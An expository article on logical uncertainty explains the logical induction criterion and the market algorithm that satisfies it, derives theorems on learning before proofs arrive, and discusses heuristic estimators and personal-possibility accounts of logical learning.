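The idea comes from an older argument for the rules of probability. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that someone considers fair individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that rational degrees of belief should not allow one. Taken literally, their standard requires logical omniscience, because a bookmaker who has computed a digit of π can make a guaranteed profit from anyone who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by considering only bookmakers who can write their orders in polynomial time, and by allowing the reasoner to lose money as long as no bookmaker's winnings grow without limit.

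The criterion therefore does not constrain prices on any particular day. A market could price 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents for its first million days and still be a logical inductor, as long as it corrected the price afterwards. Even so, Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion, including the ability to learn patterns before they are proved, which the next section describes.

### Building a market that no trader can exploit

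Garrabrant and colleagues show that this definition can be satisfied. They give an algorithm that produces a logical inductor for any deductive process. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one, which they call the trading firm, and then chooses prices at which the firm gains almost nothing.

1. *List the traders.* No general test can tell whether a program always finishes in polynomial time. The algorithm gets around this by pairing every program with every polynomial and stopping the program when it has used the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the resulting list, and the kth trader starts trading on day k.

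2. *Give them budgets.* The algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each day it checks what a copy could lose in the worlds that are plausible that day, and shrinks any order that could take the copy beyond its budget. Once a trader's possible losses reach the amount of the budget, that copy stops trading for good.

3. *Add up the orders.* The firm's order is the sum of all the copies' orders, with the copy of trader k that has budget b scaled down by a factor of 2^(k+b). Because of this scaling, all the copies together can never lose more than two dollars.

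4. *Set the prices.* The algorithm looks for prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world at all. Its total gain over all days is then less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar.

A firm with only two traders, who trade in a single sentence φ, shows why such prices exist. When φ's price is p dollars, one trader orders 0.8 − p shares and the other orders 0.2 − p, so the firm's total order is 1 − 2p. At 50 cents the total is zero, because the first trader buys 0.3 of a share and the second sells 0.3 of a share.

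When there are many sentences, the proof uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping it between zero and one dollar. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged because it is continuous. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The theorem doesn't give a way to find these prices, and applying the rule repeatedly may not reach them. In the example with two traders, the rule moves the price from 30 cents to 70 and back to 30, never reaching 50. The algorithm therefore tries one list of fractions after another until it finds one that is close enough.

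Suppose some efficient trader could exploit these prices, so that its gains had no upper limit. One of its copies has a budget large enough never to restrict it, and the firm receives a fixed share of that copy's gains. All the other copies together can lose the firm at most two dollars, so the firm's gains would have no upper limit either. But the firm's total gain always stays below one dollar, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

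The firm needs the budgets because it adds all the traders' results together. Without them, one trader's losses could cancel out another's gains, and the firm would break even while the second trader exploited the market.

### Where delay enters

The sets D_n enter the algorithm only through the traders' budgets. The price-setting step doesn't use them, so it limits the firm's gains in every world, including worlds that contradict what the deductive process has already released. When the process releases a theorem, the release changes how much each trader could lose, and this changes the theorem's price. The algorithm doesn't simply set the price to one dollar.

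Suppose that the two traders from the last example each have a budget of three dollars, and that every day for ten days, one buys 0.3 of a share of φ at 50 cents a share and the other sells the same amount at the same price. The buyer has then paid $1.50 for three shares, and the seller has received $1.50 for three. Since φ may still be true or false, each of them could be $1.50 ahead or $1.50 behind.

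On day 11 the process releases φ. Worlds in which φ is false are no longer plausible, so the buyer has certainly made money and the seller has certainly lost it. The price is still 50 cents because neither trader's formula has changed. The seller now loses 15 cents a day for certain, and after day 20 its three dollars are gone. Only the buyer's order of 0.8 − p remains, so the price rises to 80 cents. In the full algorithm, other traders on the list would pay 90 or 99 cents, and push the price towards a dollar as the sellers run out of money.

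If the proof had not arrived by day 20, the buyer would also have had to stop. Until the proof arrives, there is a plausible world in which the buyer has lost everything it spent, and the budget rule counts that possible loss in full. The same is true for a trader that has already worked out that φ is true. This matters for the later question of what happens when one part of a reasoner knows a fact before the rest.

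For scoring traders, a fact counts as settled only when the deductive process releases it or when it follows from released facts by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, once D_n contains "φ or ψ" and "not φ", ψ is true in every plausible world, even if D_n does not contain ψ. A short program determines the 10^100th digit of π, but a share in a claim about that digit could still be worth a dollar or nothing until the process settles the claim.

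Before a fact is settled, information about it can reach the prices only through trades, so the prices depend on how much computing the traders can do. The short post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* illustrates this with two markets for the same theory. The first is any logical inductor for Peano arithmetic. For each day n, there is a sentence stating that the first market prices that same sentence below 50 cents on day n. The first market's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents, since otherwise an efficient trader could profit. The second market uses the construction above, but its traders also have enough time to compute the first market's prices and so determine whether each sentence is true. The second market's prices therefore approach one dollar for the true sentences and zero for the false ones.

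Both markets satisfy the criterion. They differ on these sentences only because the second market's traders have more computing time. But the average of the two markets is not a logical inductor. It prices the true sentences at about 75 cents and the false ones at about 25 cents. Any trader can use information once it has affected a price, so even one with very little computing time could buy the sentences priced above 50 cents and sell the rest.

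### Running time and speed of learning

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. They chose its definitions to make the proofs clear, and its running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and tries out prices, which they leave unspecified. The budget check alone can require an enormous amount of computation, because it considers every plausible combination of truth values for the sentences that the traders have used. Fifty independent sentences have 2^50 combinations, or about a million billion.

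The market would need less computation each day if the traders had less time to write their orders, say about n² steps, but it would miss patterns that take longer to detect. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a general trade-off between the time spent computing each day's prices and how many days the prices take to become accurate, but they leave it as an open problem.

Because the day number determines how long traders may run, one can also get a more capable market by waiting. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, reading an ordinary logical inductor's prices only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (the nth of these is day 2^(2^n)) gives a market that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit. The proof relies on these days being so far apart that, by day 2^(2^n), a polynomial-time trader has had enough steps to carry out an exponential-time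 trader's work for day n. The waits grow quickly, however, and the fifth reading comes on day 4,294,967,296.

No amount of waiting comes with a general guarantee. One would like a formula that takes any theorem and any margin of error and gives a day after which the theorem's price always stays within that margin of one dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute such a formula, for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs. If one could, the following two searches would together decide whether an arbitrary sentence φ has a proof:

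1. Search for a proof of φ.
2. For margins of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, search for a day later than the one the formula gives on which the price of φ is still at least that margin below a dollar.

If φ has a proof, the first search finds it, and because the formula is correct, the second never succeeds. If φ has no proof, the criterion also implies that its price settles below one dollar, so the second search succeeds. One of the two searches therefore always ends and correctly shows whether φ is provable. No program can decide this for every sentence, so the formula cannot be computable.

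A reasoner that sees a price of 60 cents therefore has no general way to calculate how long the price of a provable sentence would take to become reliable.

### The final prices as a fixed market

The price of each sentence converges. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share when the price was low and sell it when the price was high. The trader would gain at least 20 cents each time and never have more than one share at risk. The limiting prices are coherent, and those of undecidable sentences lie strictly between zero and one dollar.

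A market that used these final prices from day one would fail the criterion, even though it seems at least as good as the one that reaches them only in the limit. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor showed this in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, which was online by April 2018. No computer could run such a market, because the final prices are uncomputable, but the definition of exploitation still applies to it.

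The argument needs infinitely many yes-or-no questions for which every combination of answers is consistent with the theory. The first ten questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, exactly one of which is right. The prices of these patterns must add up to one dollar, because otherwise a trader could buy or sell the whole set for a guaranteed profit. At least one pattern must therefore cost no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar, or about a tenth of a cent.

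The trader goes through the patterns from shortest to longest. Each day it sells whatever it holds and spends a dollar on the next pattern. In a fixed market it always sells at the price it paid, so it never has more than one dollar at risk. When it reaches the cheap pattern, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, and there is a plausible world in which it is at least $1,023 ahead. Patterns of twenty answers raise this figure to over a million dollars, and longer ones raise it without limit. By definition, the trader exploits the market, although it sells the shares the next day and never earns anything.

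(A comment on the post points out that its example of such questions doesn't quite work. It uses a series of statements about consistency, some of which imply others, so that certain patterns are impossible. The comment suggests a family of self-referential sentences instead.)

The algorithm described earlier avoids this problem because its prices, unlike those of a fixed market, respond to traders' orders. When the trader tries to buy a low-priced pattern, the algorithm has to raise the pattern's price that same day unless other traders are selling enough of it.

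Diffractor concluded that the criterion was probably too strict and, with others, suggested two ways to relax it. One would ignore gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero. The other would require the trader's net worth to grow and stay high. In the world where Diffractor's trader does best, it is one dollar behind most of the time and only occasionally far ahead. According to the same comment, fixed markets would still fail the criterion after this second change. The comment includes a sketch of a trader that looks for longer and longer conjunctions ("φ₁ and φ₂ and φ₃ …"), where the nth costs at most 2^(−n) dollars, and spends 2^(−n) dollars on the nth. The trader spends at most a dollar in total, but gains at least a dollar on every conjunction if all the sentences are true.

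Another reply accepts the result but denies that it is a serious problem. On this view, the criterion is interesting only for algorithms that satisfy it for *every* deductive process. The final prices come from running an inductor forever on one particular process, so they already reflect everything that process will ever release. Using them from day one requires foreknowledge, whereas induction means learning from a process one doesn't know in advance.

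Changing the deductive process shows the difference. Suppose the final prices for Peano arithmetic put an undecidable sentence at 60 cents, and the same fixed prices are used with a process that releases the theorems of Peano arithmetic and, on day 10, that sentence as well. The price stays at 60 cents, so from then on a trader that buys one share a day gains 40 cents a day without risk. The fixed market fails for the same reason as the market that priced 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents, and this trader actually earns the money.

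The reply also relies on a theorem that the criterion can be relaxed so that some fixed markets satisfy it, while any algorithm that satisfies the relaxed version for every deductive process also satisfies the original. If the theorem is right, relaxing the criterion would newly admit only algorithms made for particular processes. However, the researcher who reported the theorem was recalling unpublished work, said it might need further technical assumptions, and, when asked later, said no write-up existed yet. The case of the undecidable sentence at 60 cents does not depend on the theorem.

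## What can be believed before the computation ends

The logical induction criterion limits only what traders can win in the long run, but that limit also constrains the prices of sentences long before their proofs are found. Garrabrant and colleagues derive these constraints for infinite sequences of sentences. They call a sequence *efficiently computable* if some program can write down its nth sentence in time polynomial in n. The program doesn't have to determine whether the sentence is true. For example, the sentence "the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7" gets only slightly longer as n grows, while the known methods for settling it take at least about 10^n steps.

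Most of the theorems in "Logical Induction" concern the price of the nth sentence on day n. A market gives a sequence of sentences the right probabilities *in a timely manner* if, for any margin of error, the price of the nth sentence on day n is within that margin of the right value for all sufficiently large n.

### Learning that every case holds

Suppose that a program, prg, takes a whole number as input and always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Its running time grows very quickly, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that its output is always 0, 1 or 2. For any particular n, however, Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence φ_n, which says that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2, because a complete record of the run amounts to a proof. If φ₁ is proved on day 1, φ₂ on day 10, φ₃ on day 100 and so on, then φ₂₀ is not proved until day 10^19, but it may be possible to be confident of it earlier.

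A theorem called *Provability Induction* shows that a logical inductor doesn't have to wait. If every sentence in an efficiently computable sequence is a theorem, then

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n grows.

For all large enough n, the price of φ_n is close to a dollar by day n, although its proof does not appear until day 10^(n−1). Similarly, if the theory refutes every sentence in the sequence, the price of φ_n on day n approaches zero.

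To see why, suppose the price of φ_n on day n fell below 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could wait for such a day, buy one share, and hold it until the deductive process released the proof. The share would then be worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader would have gained more than ten cents. It could then repeat this at the next low price. It would never have more than 90 cents at risk, and its gains would have no upper limit, so it would exploit the market.

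Two details make the full proof longer. This trader jumps from buying nothing to buying a whole share, which the continuity rule forbids, so the trader in the proof buys a growing fraction of a share as the price falls. It also has to work out which of its old shares the process has settled. Checking this fully could take longer than polynomial time, so each day it runs the checks for a limited number of steps and treats a sentence as unsettled if they haven't finished. It may not detect until much later that a share has paid off, but this only delays its next purchase.

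Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to G. H. Hardy and the source of the sentences to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas, often without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he could prove it.

The choice of day n for the nth sentence is fairly arbitrary. The even-numbered sentences of an efficiently computable sequence also form an efficiently computable sequence, and so do the odd-numbered ones. The theorem applies to each half separately, so the market eventually prices at least two new sentences a day close to a dollar. The same reasoning works for sentence number n² or 10n³ + 3 on day n. Another theorem, *Persistence of Knowledge*, shows that for large n, the price of φ_n stays close to a dollar from day n onward.

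### Reaching a price early

Provability Induction does not apply when some sentences are true, others are false, and no efficient program can tell which. Garrabrant and colleagues again use digits of π, but choose their positions with the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual form, Ack(3,3) is 61 and Ack(4,4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3. Their nth sentence claims that the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7. Each sentence is easy to write down and can always be proved or refuted, but for n = 4 the number of steps that known methods would need is too large to write out in ordinary digits.

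Suppose that the market will at some point price each of these claims at ten cents, and keep it there for a long time before the process settles it. *Preemptive Learning* implies that, for large n, the price is already close to ten cents on day n. In symbols, the theorem is

lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (highest price of φ_n on day n or later).

The "lim inf" of a sequence is the highest level that the sequence eventually stays above, give or take an arbitrarily small margin. If the price of every φ_n eventually reaches ten cents, then the lim inf on the right is at least ten cents, so the lim inf on the left is too. A matching equation uses the lowest later price of each sentence to limit how high the prices can be on day n.

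Preemptive Learning holds because a trader could otherwise profit from the delay. If φ_n cost five cents on day n and reliably rose to ten cents later, the trader could buy on day n and sell after the rise, without ever knowing which digits were 7s. The theorem doesn't show that the price will ever reach ten cents, though. Prices could stay at 40 cents from day n until the claims were settled without violating it.

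### Digits that nobody can predict

The theorem that gives the figure of ten cents is *Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies*. It applies to sequences that look random to anything with a trader's resources. Imagine a rule that gives each day's sentence a weight between 0 and 1, in an attempt to pick out sentences that are unusually likely to be true. The rule has to meet the same conditions as a trader's orders. The total weight must also grow without limit, so that the rule doesn't stop after a few lucky choices. A sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if, under every rule of this kind, the weighted proportion of true sentences tends to p. For such a sequence, the theorem gives

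P_n(φ_n) → p as n grows.

If the Ackermann digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, and one in ten of them is a 7, then the price of each claim on day n approaches ten cents. It stays near that level until the process settles the claim, then goes to a dollar or zero.

Suppose instead that the price kept dropping to seven cents or less. A trader could buy at those times, limiting its risk by never holding more than one share's worth of unsettled claims at a time. After buying a thousand shares, it would have spent at most $70. About a hundred of the shares would pay a dollar each, leaving it roughly $30 ahead.

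The definition excludes the possibility that the trader happens to buy on days when 7s are especially rare. The trader's own orders form one of the permitted rules, so the proportion of true sentences among those it buys also tends to one in ten. Provability Induction is the special case in which p is 1, since every selection from a list of theorems contains only true sentences.

The conclusion about π depends on the unproved assumption that no fast method can predict the Ackermann digits even slightly better than chance. If such a method existed, a trader could use it, and the prices would move away from ten cents.

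A sequence can also be unpredictable without having a stable frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in a block are all true if a certain Ackermann digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of one half. But after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences this reasoner put at 50% will have been true. After a later, larger block of false sentences, most of them could have been false.

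This reasoner has made no mistake, so a running count of successes is a poor test here. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger version of the theorem that covers such sequences. It uses only rules that spread their weight too thinly to rely on many sentences from the same block, and it still gives a price close to 50 cents.

The market is well calibrated when the frequencies converge. If it prices sentences in an efficiently computable sequence at about 80 cents infinitely often, and the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a forecaster can make up for other mistakes by saying "80%" about some things that are certain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove that if the bias in the prices, measured with any permitted weighting rule, converges, it converges to zero. They prove a separate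 result for cases in which feedback arrives quickly enough.

### Respecting constraints between open questions

The outputs of prg may also follow no simple pattern. Provability Induction implies that "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" costs nearly a dollar on day n, but it doesn't determine the prices of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2". If these were 50, 40 and 30 cents, three incompatible possibilities would cost $1.20 in total.

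A trader could then sell one share of each for $1.20. Exactly one of the sentences is true, so the trader would eventually owe one dollar. This strategy relies only on the fact that prg(n) has one of these three values. If the total were below a dollar, the trader would buy one share of each instead. Since no trader can profit from this indefinitely, the three prices on day n must add up to nearly a dollar for large n.

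*Affine Coherence* extends this result to any constraint that one can write as a linear inequality. Let A_n be a combination such as c + a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂, where the coefficients are numbers and each sentence counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. A program has to be able to write down the combinations in polynomial time, and the total size of the coefficients must stay within a fixed limit. If A_n is worth at least b in every world consistent with the theory, then the long-run floor of its price on day n is also at least b. In full, the theorem compares three floors:

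floor of the lowest consistent value of A_n ≤ floor of P_∞(A_n) ≤ floor of P_n(A_n)

Here P_∞ is the price that the market approaches in the limit. There is a matching statement for ceilings.

Suppose that another program, helper, sometimes reports an error, and that prg(n) is 0 whenever helper(n) does so. Then a share in "prg(n) = 0" always pays at least as much as a share in "helper(n) reports an error". For large n, the market will not price an error at 60 cents and a zero at 45 cents, even if both programs would take a trillion years to run. If something raises the price of an error above that of a zero, the price of a zero must rise too.

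The market's prices can satisfy a constraint without indicating which sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true. The seven prices in a group will add up to about three dollars, but each could be about 43 cents. As proofs and other constraints come in, the individual prices may rise and fall while their total stays about the same.

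Logical induction requires less coherence than ordinary probability theory does. A logical inductor has to respect only relations that belong to an efficiently computable sequence, and it may violate each of them for a while.

### Programs that may never stop

A logical inductor can learn a good deal about which programs halt, even though Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case. Let M₁, M₂, M₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence of programs, each with its input. M_n must be quick to write down, but it may take any length of time to run.

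- If every M_n halts, the price of "M_n halts" on day n approaches a dollar.
- If the theory proves that no M_n halts, the price of "M_n halts" on day n approaches zero.
- If no M_n halts, whether or not the theory can prove it, the price of "M_n halts within f(n) steps" on day n approaches zero, for any computable function f.

A reasoner who believed that every program halts would satisfy the first of these conditions, so the difficulty is satisfying all three together. Each follows from Provability Induction. If M_n halts, the record of its run proves that it does. If M_n never halts, running it for more than f(n) steps proves that it runs that long. That run may take an enormous amount of time, but the sentence it proves is short.

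None of this contradicts Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable. The market cannot decide whether an arbitrary program halts, because there is no general way to tell when the market's prices have become reliable. If the theory cannot prove that a program runs forever, the price of "it halts" does not converge to zero. Over any computable waiting time, the market treats programs that never halt much like programs that halt only after an extremely long run.

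The same method applies to a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and it gives a logical inductor some confidence in its own axioms. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable f, the price of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches a dollar on day n as n grows. The unrestricted statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent is undecidable in Peano arithmetic, so its price settles strictly between zero and a dollar. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic can also learn to expect no short contradiction in a stronger theory, such as the standard axioms of set theory, if that theory is consistent.

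This also applies to Gödel's sentences about their own proofs, such as the sequence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10^(10^n) symbols". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each of these sentences is a theorem whose shortest proof has at least 10^(10^n) symbols, yet for large n its price is close to a dollar by day n. The market reaches this price without the extra axiom that makes a short proof possible, because it learns by induction from earlier cases.

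### How long the learning may take

All these theorems hold "for large enough n", and the trader from the proof of Provability Induction shows how large n could need to be. Suppose the deductive process settles the nth sentence on day 2^n. The trader finds φ₁₀ underpriced on day 10 and buys a share, which pays out on day 1,024. If the market is still underpricing the day's sentence then, the trader buys a share of φ₁₀₂₄, which pays out on day 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. A third share, bought on that day, would pay out on day 2^(2^1024).

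The trader gains at least ten cents each time, so in the long run it exploits any market that keeps making this mistake. But it makes only two purchases by a day that no physical reasoner will reach, so until then it does very little to correct the market's prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out in a footnote that they designed such traders to make their theorems easy to prove, and that a cleverer trader could profit sooner, for example by selling a share as soon as its price rose instead of waiting for a proof. Their theorems therefore guarantee little about the speed of learning, and a real market might learn much faster.

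The construction from the previous section gives another measure of this weakness. It limits the trading firm's gains and losses, which keeps the firm's portion of any one copy's gains below three dollars. If our trader is number 100 on the list and has a budget of one dollar, the firm's portion is 1/2^101 of the copy's gains, so the copy can win up to about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. At ten cents a share, winning that much takes more than 10^31 successful purchases, each with a far longer wait than the one before.

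The definition of "in a timely manner" sets no time limit that could be compared with such numbers. It requires only that, for every margin of error, the prices stay within that margin after some day N, and N can be any size. The earlier result that no program can compute a waiting time for every theorem doesn't rule out a useful bound for a particular sequence and a particular algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give such a bound, and they warn that convergence may take a very long time.

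### Why a single fact escapes the theorems

Even a short learning time would not guarantee a sensible price for a particular sentence on a particular day. According to another theorem, *Closure under Finite Perturbations*, if the prices in two markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both markets are logical inductors or neither is. For example, one could take a logical inductor, set every price to zero on day 23, and still have a logical inductor.

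Changing the prices on finitely many days can't make an unexploitable market exploitable, because a trader can win only a finite amount on those days and exploitation requires unlimited gains. Traders can look back at old prices, so changing the prices on day 23 might affect their later orders. But a trader's designer can write the finitely many original prices into its program, so that it trades as if nothing had changed.

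The standard deductive process settles the 10^100th digit of π on some finite day. Suppose someone changes only a logical inductor's price for "the 10^100th digit of π is a 9", setting it to 99 cents every day until then. The result differs from the original on finitely many days, so it is still a logical inductor. The criterion therefore permits groundless confidence that a theory of logical uncertainty ought to rule out.

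Garrabrant and colleagues use sequences to show that individual sentences have reasonable probabilities. A sentence such as "prg(32) = 17" belongs to the sequence "prg(n) = 17" and also to "prg(32) = n". What the market has learned from either sequence could help it price the sentence. This resembles Aaronson's point that a question can belong to many families, some easier than others. Belonging to several sequences gives a reason to hope that a sentence will have a sensible price before anyone has settled it. But the time the market needs to learn each sequence is unknown, and the sentence may come too early in all of them.

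The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct may do better than the criterion requires. It sets prices in response to traders, and a price of 99 cents for an arbitrary digit would attract sellers. How soon those sellers would have enough influence to correct the price depends on where they appear in the algorithm's list of traders.

### Estimating a fact from its structure

People usually assign probability 1/10 to each possible value of a distant digit of π without waiting for a long record of successes and failures, because they find no reason to favour one digit over another. Some researchers have tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a theory.

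Haim Gaifman's 1964 work provided the notion of coherence that logical induction uses. In a 2004 paper, *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, he proposed that a limited reasoner should assign probabilities only to a small collection of sentences, and that these probabilities need to be coherent only within that collection. For the digit of π, the collection might contain the ten possible values and the fact that exactly one is correct. The collection leaves out the calculation that determines the digit, so a probability of 1/10 for each value is coherent, but so is 99/100 for a 9 with the rest divided among the other digits. Local coherence allows reasonable estimates, but choosing among the coherent assignments requires a further principle.

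Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose such a principle in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They suggest treating two quantities as independent unless there is an argument that they are connected. Mathematicians often use this idea informally, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu credit Terence Tao with stating it in much the same form in 2012. Tao used it to explain why one should expect the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of a, b and a + b, to be true.

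A *heuristic estimator* would be an algorithm that applied the principle systematically. It would take a mathematical quantity and some arguments about that quantity, and return a best guess. A new argument could change the guess, whereas a valid proof remains valid whatever one learns afterwards.

Christiano and colleagues recommend starting with Boolean circuits, a simple setting in which gates combine true-or-false signals. Suppose an "and" gate has two input wires, each of which is true for half of all inputs to the circuit. If we presume the wires are independent, we estimate that the gate outputs "true" a quarter of the time. That estimate should rise to one half if someone then points out that the wires always carry the same signal, or fall to zero if they always carry opposite signals.

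### Counting primes without testing them

An estimate of how many primes lie between 1,000,001 and 1,000,100 shows how this works for a less artificial question. Any composite number in this range has a prime factor below 1,000. Half of all whole numbers are not divisible by 2, two thirds are not divisible by 3, four fifths are not divisible by 5, and so on. If we presume that these properties are independent, we can multiply the fractions for all 168 primes below 1,000:

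1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 × … × 996/997 ≈ 0.081

Each of the hundred numbers then has an 8.1% chance of being prime. Adding these chances together gives an expected total of 8.1 primes. (The addition doesn't require independence, since expected values always add.)

The interval contains six primes. A difference of two might be chance, since the interval is short, but the method also has a systematic error. By the prime number theorem, near a large number N about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million this is one in 13.8, which gives 7.2 primes in the interval. The product of fractions is about 12% too high, and the gap doesn't disappear for larger numbers.

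Divisibility by different primes is not quite independent when the primes are large compared with the number. For instance, no number in our interval can be divisible by three different primes above 100, because their product would be too big, but assuming independence gives this a small positive probability. Since such overlaps are rarer than the calculation assumes, the primes below 1,000 together rule out more numbers than expected, and fewer primes remain.

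A heuristic argument differs from an experiment. One could test ten numbers from the interval and multiply the number of primes found by ten, and with enough samples this method would give a good estimate. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that uses the structure of the problem, as the calculation with fractions does. Such an estimator can apply to a single question with no population to sample.

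The same reasoning gives a probability that one particular number, 1,000,003, is prime. We start with one in 13.8. Finding that the number is odd doubles the probability, since half of all numbers are odd and so is every prime except 2. Each further division that leaves a remainder raises it again.

| What a reasoner has checked | Probability that 1,000,003 is prime |
|---|---|
| Only its size | 7.2% |
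| It is not divisible by 2 | 14.5% |
| Nor by 3 | 21.7% |
| Nor by 5 | 27.1% |
| Nor by 7 | 31.7% |
| Nor by any other prime below 100 | 60% |

The number is prime, and dividing it by the remaining primes below 1,000 would prove this. Each row gives a definite estimate for one fact at one time before the division is finished. The theorems about logical inductors do not provide such estimates.

### Which arguments should count

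The table would be the same for 1,000,001, which also has no prime factor below 100. Its probability after 25 divisions is therefore 60% too. The next division, by 101, shows that it equals 101 × 9,901. Someone who wanted to mislead others into thinking it was prime could present the first 25 divisions, all of them correct, and omit the division by 101.

This makes it hard to say how an estimator should treat the arguments it receives. An advocate can steer an estimator that trusts every argument, but an estimator that discounts arguments because someone might have selected them may ignore good ones. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem is closely related. They ask whether any heuristic estimator can accept the uses of the presumption of independence that mathematicians find valid without also accepting spurious ones. Their 2022 paper lists coherence conditions that a good estimator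 should meet but does not supply an estimator that solves the problem.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) considers another condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the interval example, an estimator given both the product of fractions and the reason that the product is 12% too high should not output 8.1, because it could lower its estimate immediately. Traders in a logical inductor enforce something similar by profiting from predictable errors, but they can take a very long time to remove them. The condition on estimators would apply to each estimate from the start.

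Also, a problem's structure may not always contain enough information for a good estimate. Some mathematical facts might look like coincidences and have no explanation shorter than a full calculation. The 2024 paper's *no-coincidence principle* expresses the opposite hope, that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that can adequately explain it to the estimator.

In 2025, Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center described a more exact version of this hope in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which take a string of 3n bits and output a string of 3n bits from which the input can always be recovered. Of the possible inputs, 2^(2n) end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has about a 1 in 2^n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so we would expect about 2^n such cases. For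 n = 50, that is about a million billion. A circuit with no such cases would be an astonishing coincidence unless something in its design prevented them.

Neyman conjectures that a fast program can check explanations of why a circuit has no such cases. For every circuit that has none, the program would accept some reasonably short explanation, while for 99% of random circuits it would reject every explanation. The explanation wouldn't have to be a proof, since the program could also accept one for a few circuits that do have such cases. If the conjecture is false, any fast checker either rejects every short explanation for some circuits that have no such cases or accepts explanations for too many random circuits. An estimator that relied on such a checker could not dependably recognise the circuits without such cases, and for some of them it might still estimate about 2^n cases.

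## What it means to update on a logical fact

A reasoner that assigns sensible probabilities to the possible values of a digit of π may later finish the computation and learn the digit. Each of those probabilities should then go to 0 or 1, but it is less clear how the reasoner's other beliefs should change. Conditioning on a logical fact is no use to a logically omniscient reasoner, since it learns nothing new from a proof. A workable update rule must therefore start with a reasoner that is not logically omniscient and specify which constraints still apply to it.

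### Possibilities that a person has not ruled out

According to the Dutch book argument, a set of beliefs is irrational if it leads to bets that lose money in every possible world. The result therefore depends on which worlds count as possible. If only logically possible worlds count, the argument implies that anyone who doubts a theorem is irrational, because the theorem is true in all of them. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, credits this observation to Hacking's 1967 paper and develops Hacking's remedy, which is to count the worlds that are *personally possible*. A world is personally possible for someone until their own observation or reasoning rules it out.

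Suppose a person has opinions about three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". Before they look at how C is built, all eight combinations of true and false are personally possible, so any probabilities are acceptable, even ones that make C less likely than A. Once they see that C means "A or B", only four combinations remain. C must now be at least as probable as each of A and B, and its probability cannot exceed the sum of theirs. If they then work out that A and B cannot both be true, another combination is ruled out, and the probability of C must equal that sum. Each of these ordinary rules of probability constrains the person only after they have worked out the logical fact behind it.

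Hacking applied this idea mainly to the beliefs a person holds at a single time, and it includes no rule for revising them. When reasoning excludes some worlds, the new beliefs have to be coherent over the remaining worlds, but they don't have to be related to the old ones. For example, the idea would allow someone to raise their probability for A from 1/4 to 9/10 after learning something that had no bearing on A.

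The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci worries that the rule is empty, since any statement might be one that somebody has not yet decided. Pettigrew replies that a rule can bind each person without binding everyone to the same statements. Pettigrew has taught logic for years and has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so it would be irrational for him to doubt it, though a beginner could reasonably do so.

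The rule may also demand too much. Pettigrew considers the worry that a statement could be true in all of a person's remaining worlds without the person noticing. He answers that only their own thinking could have ruled out the other worlds, so they must have noticed. This is less convincing when the thinking happens in stages. Suppose that on Monday someone rules out every world in which A is true and B is false, and on Tuesday every world in which B is true and C is false. No remaining world has A true and C false, because Monday's step excluded those where B is false and Tuesday's excluded those where B is true. The rule then requires the person to give C at least as much probability as A, even if they have never considered the two together. After a thousand such steps over a year, their probabilities would have to be consistent with the conclusion of a long proof they had never put together.

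### Evidence that everyone already had

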